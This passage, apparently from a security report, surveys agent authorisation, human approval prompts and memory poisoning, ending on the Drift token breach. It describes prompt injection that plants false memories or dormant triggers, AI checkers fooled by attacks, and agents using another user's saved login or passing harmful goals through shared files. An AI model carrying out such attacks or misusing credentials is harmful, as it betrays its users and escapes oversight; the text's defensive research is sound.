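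Tools can also change after the company has written its rules. If a note-taking tool starts forwarding its contents to an outside service but keeps the same name and inputs, a gateway that examines only the request will not detect the change. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool have an "effect contract", a description of the data it may send and the recipients it may reach, updated with every version. For a tool run by an outside vendor, the company would largely have to rely on the vendor's description, though Zhou and Zhang suggest also running trials and monitoring network traffic.

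### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

When the briefing assistant passes the Rotterdam contract to a second agent, that agent should not receive all of the first agent's authority. Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that can be narrowed but never widened. With token exchange, the authorisation server narrows the authority, so it has to be reachable and configured for each hand-over. The holder of a macaroon, a kind of token introduced in 2014, can narrow it without contacting a server.

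Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short value from which nobody can work out the key. The document store picks a secret key K, and the chain then runs as follows in simplified form:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7741")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only the Rotterdam folder")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
```

The store gives the assistant s0. The assistant adds the folder restriction, computes s1 and passes on s1 with the list of restrictions. The next agent can add "read only" in the same way, but it cannot remove the folder restriction, because it would need s0 to compute a valid value without that restriction. When the document store receives the token, it repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with the last value, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

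Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that any system able to check a macaroon must know K and could therefore forge one. This weakness matters little when a single application issues and checks its own tokens, but an outside law firm should not be able to create tokens for the company's documents. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so anyone can use the issuer's public key to check a token but not to create one. Each holder adds a signed block of further restrictions, written in Datalog, a small logic language.

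Prakash builds a protocol on Biscuit in which the person who starts the work sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-overs. He reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attacks in his tests, which covered six categories he chose.

Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, are meant to carry the original user's identity and the context of the request through a series of services. It is unclear whether they also narrow authority. Fisher and Galluzzo expect them to help with that, but Prakash finds that the version for agents does not define a way to do so, which leaves each service with as much authority as the one before it. His finding calls for some caution because he is promoting a rival protocol, and his survey overlooks the nested "act" field when it claims that token exchange keeps no record of the delegation chain. Even if he has read the draft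 correctly, a company could still combine it with a format that does narrow authority.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues against relying on tokens at all. A token's contents stay fixed once it is issued, while circumstances change and agents attempt actions that nobody listed. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, instead store delegations as relationships in a central graph, which the authorisation service consults at every request. An employee could then let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company network. The drawback is that every check depends on the service, a dependence that macaroons and Biscuit were designed to avoid.

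### A broker that assumes the agent is hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi (August 2026) put most of these parts into one system and attacked it. They begin with eight requirements. The table gives their verdict on MCP's authorisation rules, which they judged by reading the July 2026 specification:

| Requirement | Does MCP meet it by default? |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back cryptographically to a person's grant | Partly |
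| Each hand-over can only narrow authority | No |
| A stolen token does not work for another program | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the points that enforce it | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log ties every privileged action to a delegation chain | No |
| Infrastructure, never the model, decides on access | Partly |

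LangGraph, which they ran, and CrewAI and AutoGen, whose code they inspected, met none of the eight by default, though none of the three is presented as an authorisation system. The verdicts on MCP are weaker evidence, because a second table in the same paper, which compares standards, marks MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and logging.

Their broker is a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools:

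1. Each agent proves its identity cryptographically, in the manner of SPIFFE.
2. The user's sign-in at the identity provider is the root of the first token.
3. At each hand-over the broker issues a new short-lived token, which covers only the sub-task and works only for the agent that receives it.
4. The broker checks the token and its restrictions at every tool call, without asking a model, and records the chain in a log.
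5. When someone revokes a token, every token derived from it stops working too.

Dantuluri and Sundi first attacked a runtime they had built to imitate common practice, with one broad token for all agents and a model deciding what to allow. All four attacks succeeded: misuse of the agent's legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen token, escalation through injected text, and takeover of a sub-agent. The broker stopped all four. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, though the forgery result mainly confirms that the signature check was implemented correctly.

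The more informative test measured how many actions a hijacked sub-agent could perform. In 2,000 random delegations within a synthetic environment of 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with the broad token could perform all 8,100. With the broker it could perform 1.5 on average, exactly the actions delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the gap depends on the size of the environment, but they claim that the broker's figure stays the same as a company adds systems, while the broad token's grows.

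A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less than a model takes to produce a sentence. That figure leaves out the time requests spend crossing a network in a full deployment. Prakash's protocol added 0.22 milliseconds in a working MCP connection, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running a broker and an identity service for every agent.

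The paper's experiment used no live model, and nobody has connected the broker to any of the frameworks. The broker works with abstract pairs of tools and resources, which a real gateway would have to match correctly to actual requests. VotalAI sells a product that follows the same principles. It has not released the test program, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

As with the discount table, misuse within the task is still possible. The 1.5 remaining actions may be enough for an attacker if those actions are reading the price terms and writing to Alice.

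### Choosing a plan is choosing permissions

Zhou and Zhang argue that a task often does not determine what permissions an agent should have, although fitting permissions to a task assumes that it does. The assistant can prepare the Rotterdam briefing by reading one client's history in the customer database, or by exporting every account to an outside analysis service and asking for a comparison. The second plan needs much more access, but a system that calculates the least access for that plan would approve all of it, because each permission is necessary to carry it out.

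The company would do better to start from the permissions it has already granted. The agent should look for a plan that reaches the goal at the required quality using only those permissions, and request more only if it finds none. This order also helps keep the model from setting its own permissions. If the system derives permissions from whatever plan the model proposes, an attacker can use an injected sentence to gain wider access by making a plan that needs more permissions look sensible.

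MiniScope takes a proposed plan and selects the permissions that cover it, whereas Prudentia uses the company's rules and labels on the data to guide the planning. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access before it settles on a plan. Plans can still be hard to compare because one may read more sensitive records inside the company while another sends less sensitive ones outside it, and there is no formula for deciding which is worse.

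### Two agents and one budget

The manager lets her assistant spend up to €500 on her trip to Rotterdam. The assistant gives one sub-agent a token to spend up to €500 on flights and another a token to spend up to €500 on hotels. The flight costs €350 and the hotel €300. Each token is properly narrowed and each purchase is within its limit, but together the sub-agents have spent €650.

Narrower tokens do not solve this well. If the assistant gave each sub-agent €250, the total would be safe, but the flight would fail even if the hotel turned out to cost only €100. A token issued before the spending cannot include the amount already spent. The company needs a shared record, and the system has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two requests cannot both be approved for the last €300. *ToolFence* combines its check and reservation for this reason.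 Every gateway then has to consult the record, which gives up some of the independence that makes macaroons and Biscuit attractive.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how two simultaneous payment requests can read the same balance and both pass, whoever submits them. This problem predates agents. Their company, ChainIT, sells a system that reserves the amount first, but the paper presents only a design, with no tests.

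The older remedy for repeated requests may not work with agents. Conventional software that gets no reply from an airline can retry with the same identifier, which lets the airline recognise the duplicate. An agent might instead switch to another airline's tool or split the booking in two, leaving no service able to link the requests. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the first €350 reserved until the airline confirms what happened. If the system releases the money too early, the manager may get two flights, but if it waits too long, the hotel agent cannot finish.

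### What people catch when the agent asks

Rules can't settle some decisions, such as whether a request for wider access is reasonable. Companies usually send these to the user, but people grow careless when asked repeatedly, as they do with sign-in prompts, a problem known as consent fatigue.

The largest measurements concern coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had little to lose in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code.

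In two smaller studies, people were more alert but still unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Sessions in both studies were short and contained many harmful requests, which probably helped people stay alert.

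Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work on files, and 80 of them involve automatic approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, approving a command to run a setup script approves whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit or to meet a deadline.

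Letting people set rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts. Some of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The share of excess actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved every action separately. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Yan did not test why the people who set rules were more lenient.

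Another approach, described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on an outline of the work. Anthropic's figures are somewhat encouraging, since users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed and only 3% of individual requests. However, a developer may reject a plan because she dislikes the design, not because she has spotted a danger. Even if the sales manager approved a plan to "read the client's emails and send a summary", the plan would not specify what the summary contains.

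A second model can also review the agent's actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the company now uses it by default on several of its plans. The check runs separately from the agent, but it is also a model, so an attacker can try to fool it. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Fixed rules are still useful alongside the check, and in Anthropic's product most of the customer's rules apply before the model reviews anything. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let its agents work longer without interruption.

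When a person must decide, the approval prompt should contain what she needs to know, and her approval should cover only what she saw. Blackburn and colleagues mention two people approving a payment on a screen that does not match the file the bank later receives. Hossain and colleagues studied a subtler failure, in which each step is allowed but the result is not. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

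The study compared four kinds of prompt. People approved 55% of harmful requests with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the request, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Approval fell to 24.2% when the prompt also included the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices. This last improvement is uncertain because the statistical interval includes no effect. People also took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt and refused slightly more legitimate requests. When the harm depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without the description of the effect.

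Such prompts are practical only if they are rare. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to one exact effect. These designs needed an average of 0.75 prompts per ordinary task across 97 tasks. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the figure measures how often users would be interrupted, not how well they would decide. With one prompt at the end, the sales manager might well read the summary and check Alice's address before approving. She is much less likely to do so if the assistant has already asked her to approve each email it opened.

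## Memory that carries instructions into later sessions

An approval for one exact message lapses once the assistant sends it, and a token limited to one task expires, but the notes the assistant saved during the task remain. The assumption that what someone reads in one session does not govern the next was probably the soundest of the six for people. Developers give agents persistent memory so that what an agent reads in one session will govern later ones.

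### What an agent keeps, and who decides

An agent's context, the text that the model receives at each step, disappears when the session ends. Its persistent memory remains and can hold several kinds of material:

- A saved fact records something about the user or her work, such as that the Rotterdam client dislikes phone calls.
- A summary condenses a conversation that has outgrown the context or come to an end.
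- A past-task record notes what the agent tried and how it turned out, so that it can repeat what worked.
- A skill is a set of steps, such as how to prepare a client briefing, that the agent follows whenever a similar task comes up.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, consider skills a more damaging target than other kinds of memory, because a skill directly controls what the agent does. They describe four ways an entry gets into memory: the user can tell the agent to remember something, the model can follow the developer's standing instructions to keep whatever seems relevant, the program can summarise automatically at a set length, or the agent can decide that a finished task is worth turning into a skill. The user makes the choice only in the first case, and even then the model may mistake a sentence in a document for the user's request.

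Products also differ in which software writes to memory. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that talks to the user saves entries through a memory tool, according to Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) in *Hidden in Memory*. In add-on systems such as Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and chooses what to keep, sometimes after the session ends.

In a later session, the program may add every stored entry to the context, search for entries similar to the user's request, or have a second model choose the relevant ones. Dash and colleagues tested two general-purpose agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the standing instructions at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

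### Why signing in again does not clear a bad entry

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's persistent memory. For example, a supplier's document might contain hidden text designed to make the sales manager's assistant record, falsely, that she wants price summaries copied to an address outside the company.

| Day | What happens | What sign-in and access control register |
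|---|---|---|
| Monday | The assistant reads the document at the manager's request | A permitted read |
| Monday | It saves the false preference | Usually nothing, because the memory belongs to the assistant |
| Thursday | The manager signs in again and confirms the prompt on her phone, and the assistant gets new tokens | A sound sign-in from her own laptop |
| Thursday | She asks for a price summary, and the program retrieves the entry and adds it to the model's context | Usually nothing |
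| Thursday | The assistant sends her the summary and copies in the outside address | A permitted message, sent with a valid token |

Signing in again replaces the session and the tokens, but the entry is attached to the manager's account with the assistant, so the program loads it into the new session as it would a true preference. Changing her password or cancelling every token would not delete it. A token includes its issuer, the application it is for and its expiry time, which an application can use to reject it. Memory entries often lack this information, and Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for recording where an entry came from.

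The attacker takes no part in Thursday's session, and the request contains nothing hostile. An investigator would have to find the memory entry and trace it to a document the assistant read three days earlier.

Controls outside the model still work on Thursday. A gateway that accepts only recipients from the customer database's contact field would block the outside address, whether the assistant got it from a new email or from memory. Memory poisoning gives injected text more time and more opportunities to affect the assistant, but it does not expand the assistant's permissions.

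### Written, retrieved, acted on

A poisoned memory entry does harm only if the agent saves it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Researchers have begun to measure these steps separately.

Pulipaka and colleagues hid false memories about the user in realistic documents such as legal filings, code and news articles. One model refined a reusable template for this by trial and error, using another model's criticism. The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models. For 400 of the false memories, they also opened a new session without the document to check whether the agent followed the memory. The table below covers the 200 meant to change the agent's actions, such as how it handles files.

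Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases against OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) combined tasks from office work, travel, banking and team chat into long sequences. They added one hostile instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task, and let the agent continue, testing five memory systems. The table gives their results with GPT-5.6 Luna and an instruction they had not yet tuned.

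| Experiment | Agent wrote the entry | Later session retrieved it | Agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, six models | 6.5% to 97.0% | 94% to 98% for a related request, 13% to 18% for an unrelated one | 60% to 89%, once retrieved for a related request |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34.3% | Not measured separately | 17.4%, once written |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 66.7% | Not measured separately | 64.7%, once written |
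| Yang and colleagues, five memory systems | 60.8% to 98.9% | 33.4% to 89.8% of later tasks | 13.9% to 23.7%, once retrieved |

The high figures in the last column can mislead because they exclude attacks that failed at an earlier step. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran all the steps together, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests, depending on the model. Getting a false entry into memory was hardest with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and easiest with GPT-5.4. The results also depended on how the model received documents and memory tools. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when it received them in the arrangement used for Claude or Gemini.

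Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude both saved the false memory 24 times out of 25, so the live products had no extra protection that reliably stopped these attacks. This is not a success rate for attacks in general, since they had picked ones that worked.

In the study by Dash and colleagues, multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Because both agents ran the same model, the gap must come largely from how they handle memory. Hermes saves entries more readily and gives the model all of them in every session. The study has two limitations. Other models may behave differently, and in the email, chat and web cases the hostile text arrived as a labelled block beside the request instead of through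 a tool.

Yang and colleagues found much weaker effects per task, partly because the later tasks were whatever came next in the sequence. They then had a model tune the hostile instruction to each memory system, and the tuned instruction took effect in 9% to 46% of later tasks and at least once in 30% to 71% of runs.

In most of these runs the memory was empty at the time of the attack, which makes the attack easier. When Yang and colleagues first filled it with about 48 ordinary conversations, the instruction took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks. In one system, Letta, it never took effect, but in another, Memora, it did so at least once in 45% of runs. Even at a low rate per task, the instruction can take effect repeatedly in a company whose assistants run hundreds of tasks a week.

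An entry can also affect an agent many sessions later. In sequences of up to 60 tasks, the effect weakened as sessions passed for four of the five systems, but Letta still carried out the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. This is probably because Letta includes a core section of memory in every session's context.

The attacks that are hardest to recognise can be the most effective. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest, a single false entry, such as a wrong server address, misleads the agent by itself. In the second, the attacker plants several fragments that are harmless separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In the third, a dormant entry has no effect until a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report. Without defences, the models gave the attacker's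 answer in 45% of cases with a single false entry, 52% with fragments, and 77% with dormant entries.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) similarly reports that agents that mostly resist an injected instruction when they read it remain vulnerable to one that takes effect later. It compares conversation history, memory and skills, and finds skills the most vulnerable.

None of these experiments measured how often companies suffer such attacks. Dash and colleagues cite reports of the problem in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the reports don't show how common it is.

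### When colleagues share one memory

Some workplace assistants keep one memory for a whole chat channel, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in a different paper also called *MemPoison*. Shared memory can expose one person's information to another even without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent records one member's preferred methods in a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first member's unpublished plans.

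So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured a more dangerous version, in which the shared memory contains login details. They stored 763 past logins in one memory in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications with 99 users. For 84.7% of the applications that a task required, the memory search returned another user's login. The agents rarely used it. DeepSeek Flash acted in someone else's account in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30.

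So and colleagues then built a deliberately bad case. They replaced the user's login for one application with another person's valid login, worded as if it were the user's. Seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs, and in up to 43% of runs they changed the other person's account. Like a confused deputy, the agent used one person's authority on behalf of another. In one run, DeepSeek bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every automatic check that it had completed the task.

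So and colleagues note that the bad case does not estimate how often such misuse happens. Misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own login was also in memory, and a well-run company would keep passwords out of an agent's memory altogether. But a shared memory will lack some users' own logins, because nobody has saved an entry for everything. In the simulated store, for 79.5% of the required applications, every login the search returned belonged to someone else.

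### Checking entries before the agent saves them

This table lists some of the dozen defences that Gao and colleagues compared. It shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer and, in the last column, how often models got tasks right with no hostile entry in memory.

| Defence | Single false entry | Fragments | Dormant entry | All attacks | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
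| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Ranking entries by how reliable their source is | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Checking each new entry for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Having a model judge each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Several of these methods together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |
| Rejecting text with unusual wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

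Checking entries as the agent saves them works well against a single false entry, because the harmful content is already present. These checks work less well against fragments and dormant entries, which are harmless on their own when saved. Ranking entries by source helped mainly against fragments, because the attacker needs the agent to retrieve all of them, and demoting even one can break the attack.

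Almost all the defences did little harm to performance on the benchmark's ordinary tasks. The exception, which rejects text that a model assigns a low probability, lost a third of the correct answers and barely reduced the attacks. Gao and colleagues got much better results from a version they adapted, so the standard settings probably caused the poor results.

Filters designed for prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks containing an obvious command but only 42.5% of those that stated a plausible fact or described a past task. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Dash and colleagues conclude that the check must happen when the agent saves an entry and must consider what the agent is allowed to store, because a false company policy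 reads like a true one.

Developers can also instruct the model not to form memories from outside documents. With carefully tuned instructions, Pulipaka and colleagues cut the rate at which several models stored false memories to almost zero, and the models still saved what users directly asked them to. When the attacker could adapt to the instructions, the rate went back up from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

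A detection probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The best probes that Pulipaka and colleagues trained ranked a poisoned document above a clean one 93% to 99% of the time, and 125 training documents were enough for good results. A company can use such a probe only if it can see the activations, which rules out most models it rents from a vendor. The company could instead have a separate model scan documents before the assistant reads them. The best scanner in the study located the hostile passages very accurately.

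### Labels, separation and expiry

Software can label a memory entry by where it came from or whom it concerns more reliably than it can detect harmful content, because the program tracks who is signed in and which tool returned a document.

So and colleagues compared pairs of notes that were identical except that one had the owner's name in each line. Adding the name reduced use of another person's account from 92 of 305 runs to 1. When they instead appended the owner as a tag at the end of a line, one model stopped misusing logins completely, but two others still did so in 28 of 35 runs. Naming owners also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained no errors.

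Misuse largely returned when the name was wrong, so the name has to come from the sign-in rather than from what the model infers from the conversation. So et al. treat labels as a second layer behind access control because the model may ignore a label.

Partitioning memory by user was the only arrangement in the study that removed the exposure itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could block leaks between them: separate stores, a filter on the owner recorded with each entry, or an ownership check after retrieval. The filter and the ownership check also keep the decision outside the model.

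Separation makes a team assistant less useful, because its purpose is to let members use what others have told it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that a company can use to allow some sharing. When an agent writes an entry to shared memory, the entry may keep or narrow its audience but never silently widen it. Macaroons apply the same principle of attenuation to permissions. Separation also would not protect the sales manager in the example, because her own assistant read the supplier's document and saved the false preference in her own memory.

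An expiry date on memory entries would limit how long a poisoned entry can do harm, but none of these experiments tested this. Gao and colleagues leave gradual forgetting to future work. The nearest test is of a cap on memory length, one of the defences that Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare in *PerMIT*. They used Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant a dormant entry through a tool and activate it in a later session. When the agent searched its memory by similarity, the cap reduced successful attacks on Kimi K2.5 from 80% to 10%. On two other models the rate rose by ten points, and a usefulness score fell from 99 to 82 on GPT-5.4. The attack rates change in steps of five points, so each is probably based on few attempts.

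Expiry may also fail because an agent that acts on a poisoned entry can write a new entry about what it did. Yang and colleagues found that in 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which hostile content came back, at least some of it came from such newer entries. If each new entry gets a fresh date, the hostile content will not expire as long as the agent keeps using it. Giving new entries the date of the original source would solve this, but only if the program tracks that source through every rewrite.

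Summaries make it harder to label memory by how trustworthy its sources are. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for contaminated content that passes through a summary and then returns in another form. If the sales manager's assistant condensed forty emails into one paragraph, the label on that paragraph would have to reflect the least trustworthy email.

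### A gate with a proof

PerMIT, a memory design by Jiang and colleagues, is built on labels that it enforces outside the model. It trusts only what the user typed and the exact values that someone confirmed, and treats everything from a tool, web page or file as untrusted.

The model that plans the work and calls tools cannot read untrusted entries. A second model can read them but has no tools. When the planning model needs something from an untrusted entry, it receives a handle, a reference that stands for the value without revealing it. Before the planning model can read the value or use it in a sensitive action, the program pauses and shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or a separate verifying model, who accepts or refuses.

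Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and have checked the core of the proofs by computer. One is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something confirmed for that tool, character for character. The other concerns the planning model's behaviour:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but different untrusted content in memory. DT is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is the sequence of the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. If the gate displayed the same things and the same decisions were made there in both runs, the agent behaved identically. Untrusted content in memory can therefore influence the agent only through the gate.

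The proof depends on the program labelling sources correctly and displaying values accurately, and on the judgement of whoever decides at the gate. In the Trojan Hippo tests, no attacks succeeded against PerMIT when a model was the verifier. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded up to 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its result adds little evidence that PerMIT works. Nobody has yet run an attack that searches for wording to fool the verifiers, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

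They measure usefulness as a harmonic mean over seven abilities, which drops to zero if the agent loses any one of them completely:

| Searchable memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82 | 67 | 54 | 99 |
| Blocking untrusted tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier policy with provable guarantees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PerMIT, with the model verifying for itself | 90 | 87 | 89 | 79 |

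PerMIT is the only one of these defences that kept all of the agent's abilities, and with three of the four models it scored above the undefended agent. Part of that gain comes from its better memory search, not from the gate. With the fourth model, GPT-5.4, the score fell by 20 points.

The guarantee is also limited. A confirmation covers one value at one tool and remains valid for later calls, whatever the task and the other values. If the manager confirms the discount table for an email to a colleague, and on another day confirms a client's address, the rules would allow an email that sends the table to the client. Someone can also confirm a false fact, so a trusted value may be untrue. If people do the confirming, they may tire of it as they do of other prompts. The tests used verifying models and an idealised user who always decided correctly, so they don't show what a busy employee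 would approve.

In PerMIT, an entry in shared memory needs no further review once enough different users have confirmed it. This cut each person's approvals by 38% in a simulated community of 120 users. In a live test with AI agents, none of the 12 hostile entries submitted reached that status. Hostile entries are more likely to reach it when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely in a company where every employee's verifier runs on the same model.

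### Malware, mail rules and browser extensions

A sceptic can point out that attackers have always had ways to persist after a sign-in session ends. Malware stays on a laptop, a forwarding rule stays in a mailbox, and a malicious browser extension runs in every new session. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* itself compares agent memory to browser cookies and matches the standard attacks on websites to similar attacks on memory. Security teams that know these attacks already know to look for what an intruder left behind.

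A poisoned memory entry can fairly be compared to a forwarding rule, but in some respects it is weaker. A forwarding rule copies every message, while the instructions in *MemoryDojo* took effect in a minority of later tasks, and in very few once the memory was full of ordinary conversations.

The two attacks differ most in how they get in. Someone has to install an extension, and a company can prevent that by allowing only approved ones. A poisoned memory entry requires only that the assistant read a document and save a note about it, which it does routinely, so a company can't block that step entirely without blocking memory.

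A false memory is also harder to clean up than a bad forwarding rule, which stands out in a list of rules. An administrator could list an assistant's memories too, if the product allows it, but a false preference looks like the true ones, and only the user may know that she never expressed it. Deleting the entry may also leave newer copies behind. Skills are easier to review because there are fewer of them and each is a set of instructions that someone can read. A company could reasonably require approval before any agent uses a new skill, as it might for a new browser extension.

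A company can also restore the old assumption by switching memory off. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, agents without memory averaged between 4 and 18 out of 100 across the seven abilities, compared with 68 to 99 for undefended agents with searchable memory, though those tests were designed to measure what memory adds. Even with memory off, an agent that can write to shared documents can leave notes there. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, and some of them passed the goals on through shared files.

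## Withdrawing access from an agent that remembers

Suppose the sales manager moves to the product team. She keeps her account and laptop but should no longer see prices or client records, and her assistant has worked with both for a year. An administrator removes her from the sales group at the identity provider, ends her session there and makes her sign in again. These steps leave a good deal of access open, much of which would also remain open for an employee who had never used an agent.

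| What exists on the day she moves | What happens to it | Would it survive without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Her session at the identity provider | It ends | No |
| Sessions already open in applications | They run until they expire, unless the application learns of the change | Yes |
| Refresh tokens that the assistant's supplier holds | They work until they expire or someone cancels them at each application | Yes, for any program she has connected |
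| Scheduled jobs, such as a Monday price report | They keep running on a stored credential or a service account | Yes, for a report she scheduled in the database herself |
| Sub-agents in the middle of a task | They carry on until their own tokens expire | Partly, since a colleague helping her would also carry on until someone mentioned the move |
| Copies and summaries in the assistant's memory | They stay | Partly, since she remembers some prices and may have exported files |

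The application determines what a surviving token can still reach. If the customer database looks up the manager's role at every request, the assistant loses access to the client records once her new role reaches the database, even though its token is still valid. If the database relies on permissions written into the token, the assistant keeps its access until the token expires. If nobody changes her role in the database, the assistant can keep renewing its access for as long as the refresh token lasts.

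Withdrawing access is simpler in principle when someone leaves the company, because the company can disable the whole account, but companies often do this incompletely. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the accounts attackers get into with stolen passwords very often belong to people whose employer removed only some of their access, or are old service accounts with no clear owner.

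Withdrawing access therefore does not necessarily end exposure, for people or agents. They differ most in memory. The manager will remember that the Rotterdam client gets 15%, and companies accept this because she will forget most of the other terms and knows that she should not use them. Her assistant keeps the exact figures, and nothing causes it to treat them differently after the move. If someone on the product team asks her how discounts work, the assistant may retrieve the Rotterdam terms as the best match. However, a company can delete an assistant's memory, but not an employee's.

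### The Drift breach

Tokens that stay valid after they are needed are also useful to attackers. In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. The tokens connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, a widely used customer database. In a statement reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said that attackers had gained access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens.

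Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large volumes of records from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, so Google's analysts believe they mainly wanted credentials. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

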